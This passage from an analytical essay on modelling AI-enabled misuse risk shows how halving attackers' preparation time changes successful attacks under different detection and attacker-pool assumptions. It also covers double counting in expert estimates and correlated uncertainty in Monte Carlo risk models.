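| Expected successes (p = 5%) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 2.65 |
| Chance of at least one success | 25% | 54% | 2.1 |

Arrests stay at ten a year because ten people are always preparing, each with a detection hazard of 1 per year. An agency that tracked only its arrests would see no change while successful attacks more than doubled.

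With AI, successes rise 2.65-fold, because the number of attempts started rises 1.61-fold and the escape probability rises 1.65-fold. Starts don't double because arrests were already cutting 63% of attempts short, so the average attempt without AI lasted 7.6 months rather than 12. With AI it lasts 4.7 months. Assuming that starts double would give a 3.3-fold rise, or 0.96 successes a year, which is a quarter too many.

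The 2.65 also equals 1 + 1.65. Without AI, an attacker who avoids arrest for 12 months carries out one attack in that time. With AI, the attacker needs to avoid arrest for only six months to carry out a first attack, which makes it 1.65 times as likely as the single attack without AI. A second attack still requires avoiding arrest for the full 12 months, so it is exactly as likely as that single attack.

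### Four answers to the same speed-up

The same halving of preparation time has different effects depending on the population and on how detection works. These are the ratios of successful attacks with AI to those without, once any initial surge has passed:

| | Detection risk per action | Detection risk per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inflow | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| Constant pool | 2.0 | 2.65 |

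If detection depends on actions, a constant pool does everything twice as fast, so starts, arrests and completed attacks all double. If detection depends on elapsed time, arrests stay level in a constant pool and fall by 38% with a fixed inflow. Arrest figures could therefore help show which case applies.

The pool of attackers can stay constant without instant replacements. Suppose ten new attackers appear each year and each keeps attacking until the police arrest them. With δ at 1 per year, each is active for a year on average, so about ten are active at any time. Each completes an average of 0.58 attempts before arrest without AI and 1.54 with it, the same figures as before. The important question is whether people try again after completing an attempt, and we can't answer it by counting new recruits.

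Gaps between attempts move the result towards the fixed-inflow figure. *Restart could optimize the probability of success in a Bernoulli trial* extends the formula to include a time penalty at each restart. If every attempt, including one that follows a completed attack, begins with three idle months, the ratio falls from 2.65 to 2.26. It falls to 1.93 with a year's gap and approaches 1.65 as the gap grows very long. If the gap comes only after an arrest, however, the ratio stays at 2.65, because AI reduces arrests and working time per completed attack by the same factor.

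Variation in preparation times also lowers the ratio. For a constant pool with detection per unit of time, the ratio is 2.22 if T has two equal exponential stages and 2.0 if T is exponential. Exponential times are memoryless, so in that case an arrest doesn't set the pool back. Multiplying the separate effects would give 2.9 and 2.7, both too high.

### One time saving in several estimates

The same mistake can go unnoticed in expert estimates. Suppose experts are told that AI halves preparation time and then answer three separate questions. They double the number of attempts, raise the success probability 1.65-fold because fewer attackers get caught, and raise the number of attackers by a third because fewer people give up partway. Multiplying these gives 4.4, but the answers overlap. Arrests were already cutting many attempts short, so halving preparation time less than doubles the number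 of attempts. People who give up partway already counted as attackers when they started, so fewer of them giving up doesn't add attackers.

The remedy is to define each parameter so that a given effect can enter only once. One workable set is:

| Parameter | Definition | When a time saving changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People preparing an attack, including those who will give up or face arrest | If speed attracts people or changes how long they stay active |
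| Preparation time | Time to complete an attempt if nobody intervenes | Always |
| Detection | Hazard per unit of time, plus the risk from each visible action | If attackers expose themselves more or less |
| Success probability (p) | Chance that a completed attempt works | If attackers use the saved time to prepare better |

The model can then calculate starts and escapes from these parameters, so experts don't have to estimate the effects of the same speed-up twice. If an existing model takes "attempts per year" as an input, its instructions should state whether the figure includes attempts that end in arrest. If the figure covers only completed attempts, the 2.65 already includes the better chance of escape, and multiplying by 1.65 again would count that improvement twice, giving 4.4.

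Murray and colleagues apply several rules of this kind in their cyber models. In some models, complete failure at the preparatory steps reduces the number of attempts per year, not the chance of success. Better preparation then raises the success rates of later steps. Some models also set the chance of evading defences to 100%, because the estimates for other steps already include the risk of getting caught. A user who added a separate chance of evasion to such a model would count that risk twice.

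They also ask experts for the chance of each step given success in the previous one. This matters when several steps depend on the same skill. Suppose half of attackers can complete both of two steps and the other half can complete neither. Everyone who passes the first step also passes the second, so the chance of passing both is 50% × 100% = 50%. Multiplying the overall success rates of the two steps, 50% each, would wrongly give 25%.

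The number of attackers and their success rate also need to be combined carefully. If AI attracts ten novices, each with a 1% chance of success, to a pool of ten attackers who each have a 5% chance, and everyone makes one attempt a year, the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year. Doubling the number of attackers and keeping the chance of success at 5% would give 1. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the overall chance of success, although a higher chance could attract more people.

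### Why independent draws misstate the spread

Risk models usually represent uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every parameter, calculates the risk and repeats this thousands of times. If the draws are independent, the simulation can produce combinations that make no sense.

For example, suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to halve preparation time or to have no effect. In the constant pool with detection per unit of time, successes then either rise 2.65-fold or stay the same. A simulation that draws the increases in starts and in escapes separately gives four equally likely results:

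| Rise in starts | Rise in escapes | Rise in successes | True probability | Probability with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.61 | 1 | 1.61 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0% | 25% |
| 1.61 | 1.65 | 2.65 | 50% | 25% |

The two middle rows are impossible in this model because the same time saving causes both increases. Drawing the two increases independently halves the chance of the worst outcome, lowers the average rise from 1.82 to 1.73 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.59.

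Drawing the attempt rate and success rate independently can also exaggerate the spread in expected successes. Suppose attackers make either 10 careful attempts a year with a 5% success rate or 20 hasty ones with a 2.5% rate. Expected successes are 0.5 a year in both cases, but independent draws would give values from 0.25 to 1.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a related problem in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) called the state-of-knowledge correlation. If analysts estimate the failure rates of several similar pumps from the same data, any error in that estimate affects all the pumps. Ignoring this shared error makes both the average risk and the uncertainty around it too low. Suppose the failure probability is equally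 likely to be 1% or 3%, and an accident requires two pumps to fail. Drawing a value separately for each pump gives an average accident probability of 0.04%, while using the same value for both gives 0.05%.

Their remedy is to draw one value in each run and use it for every component that shares the estimate. They prefer this to first checking whether the correlation matters, since the check can take as much work as including the correlation. They also warn that sharing a value doesn't account for common-cause failures, where one event disables several components. Attack models need the same distinction. Uncertainty about p can affect the estimate for every attacker even if the attackers have nothing in common, but attackers who share a method that doesn't work all fail together.

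The equivalent for AI speed-ups is to draw the compression factor c once per run and calculate both starts and escapes from it. Murray and colleagues' models already have a suitable structure. They are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each quantity depends on the ones that point to it, and an AI system's benchmark score feeds into the estimates for many factors. Each run also takes all its factors from one expert, so a pessimist's attempt rate goes with the same pessimist's success rate. This preserves much of the dependence, but not the part that comes from each expert's own uncertainty about how much time AI saves. Adding c to the network would capture that part too.

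### The dispute over terrorism risk formulas

Terrorism analysts were debating whether risk factors are independent well before AI became a concern. Several methods for setting priorities in US infrastructure protection used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that the limitations of such methods can make them worse at directing resources to where they would reduce risk most. *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) discusses the correlations among the formula's factors.

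Ignoring the correlation between attempt rate and success rate can change which risk looks larger. Suppose scenario A has either five attempts a year at a 2% success rate or 15 at 8%, with equal probability, and scenario B always has ten attempts a year at 6%. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 0.5 successes a year for A and 0.6 for B, so B looks worse. The true average for A is 0.65, because its high attempt rate and high success rate occur together.

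The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break risk into parts, but concluded that simply multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. The same seems right for AI misuse, where analysts still have to work out how attempts and success probability depend on each other.

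That work quickly becomes unmanageable in large models, since five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters form 45. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that most current models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is "rarely justified". They see a strong practical case for models with few parameters, because estimating every correlation can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. Using c to calculate both starts and escapes fits this advice, since it captures an important dependence without adding a correlation to estimate.

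### Which unknowns matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the constant pool with detection per unit of time. As before, AI speeds up nine of the 12 months by a factor of three, except where a row lists a different value.

| Assumption changed | Successes per year without AI | With AI | Ratio | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.77 | 2.65 | 0.48 |
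| Fixed inflow of ten a year | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.12 |
| Detection per action | 0.29 | 0.58 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Weak detection (δ = 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.98 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Strong detection (δ = 3) | 0.08 | 0.43 | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| AI speeds up only three months | 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| AI speeds up all 12 months | 0.29 | 1.26 | 4.3 | 0.97 |

Over these ranges, the share of preparation that AI can shorten has the largest effect on the number of added successes, which varies from 0.09 to 0.97, and the type of population has the second largest. But with a fixed inflow and detection per action, even a large speed-up would have no lasting effect. An analyst should therefore determine whether attackers try again and how they get caught before estimating c precisely.

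How much detection strength matters depends on what the analyst already knows. If ten attackers are known to be active, AI adds between 0.35 and 0.50 successes a year across the whole range of δ, even though it multiplies the success rate by anywhere from about 2 to 5.5. If the analyst knows only that there were 0.29 successes a year before AI, that figure would rise to 0.60 if detection is weak and to 1.6 if it is strong, because strong detection would mean that about 37 attackers had been active and the police had been stopping most of their attempts.

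The ratio of 5.5 also depends on every attempt taking exactly the same time. If each attempt has two exponentially distributed stages, the ratio under strong detection is only 2.5, and if the total attempt time is exponentially distributed, the ratio is 2.0 regardless of how strong detection is.

Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis as a partial check on models that nobody can test against real catastrophes. If the result barely changes when a parameter varies widely, errors in that parameter matter less. Murray and colleagues ran a related test on their cyber models and found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk. But the test varied them within a fixed formula, so it couldn't show how much the risk estimate depends on whether attackers try again or on how detection works.

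Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing several models with different structures, as the two-by-two table does on a small scale. A safeguard that restores the original preparation time removes all the uplift in every cell that has any, so an analyst can recommend it without knowing which cell is right. The value of faster police work, however, depends on whether attackers risk detection every day or only when they act.
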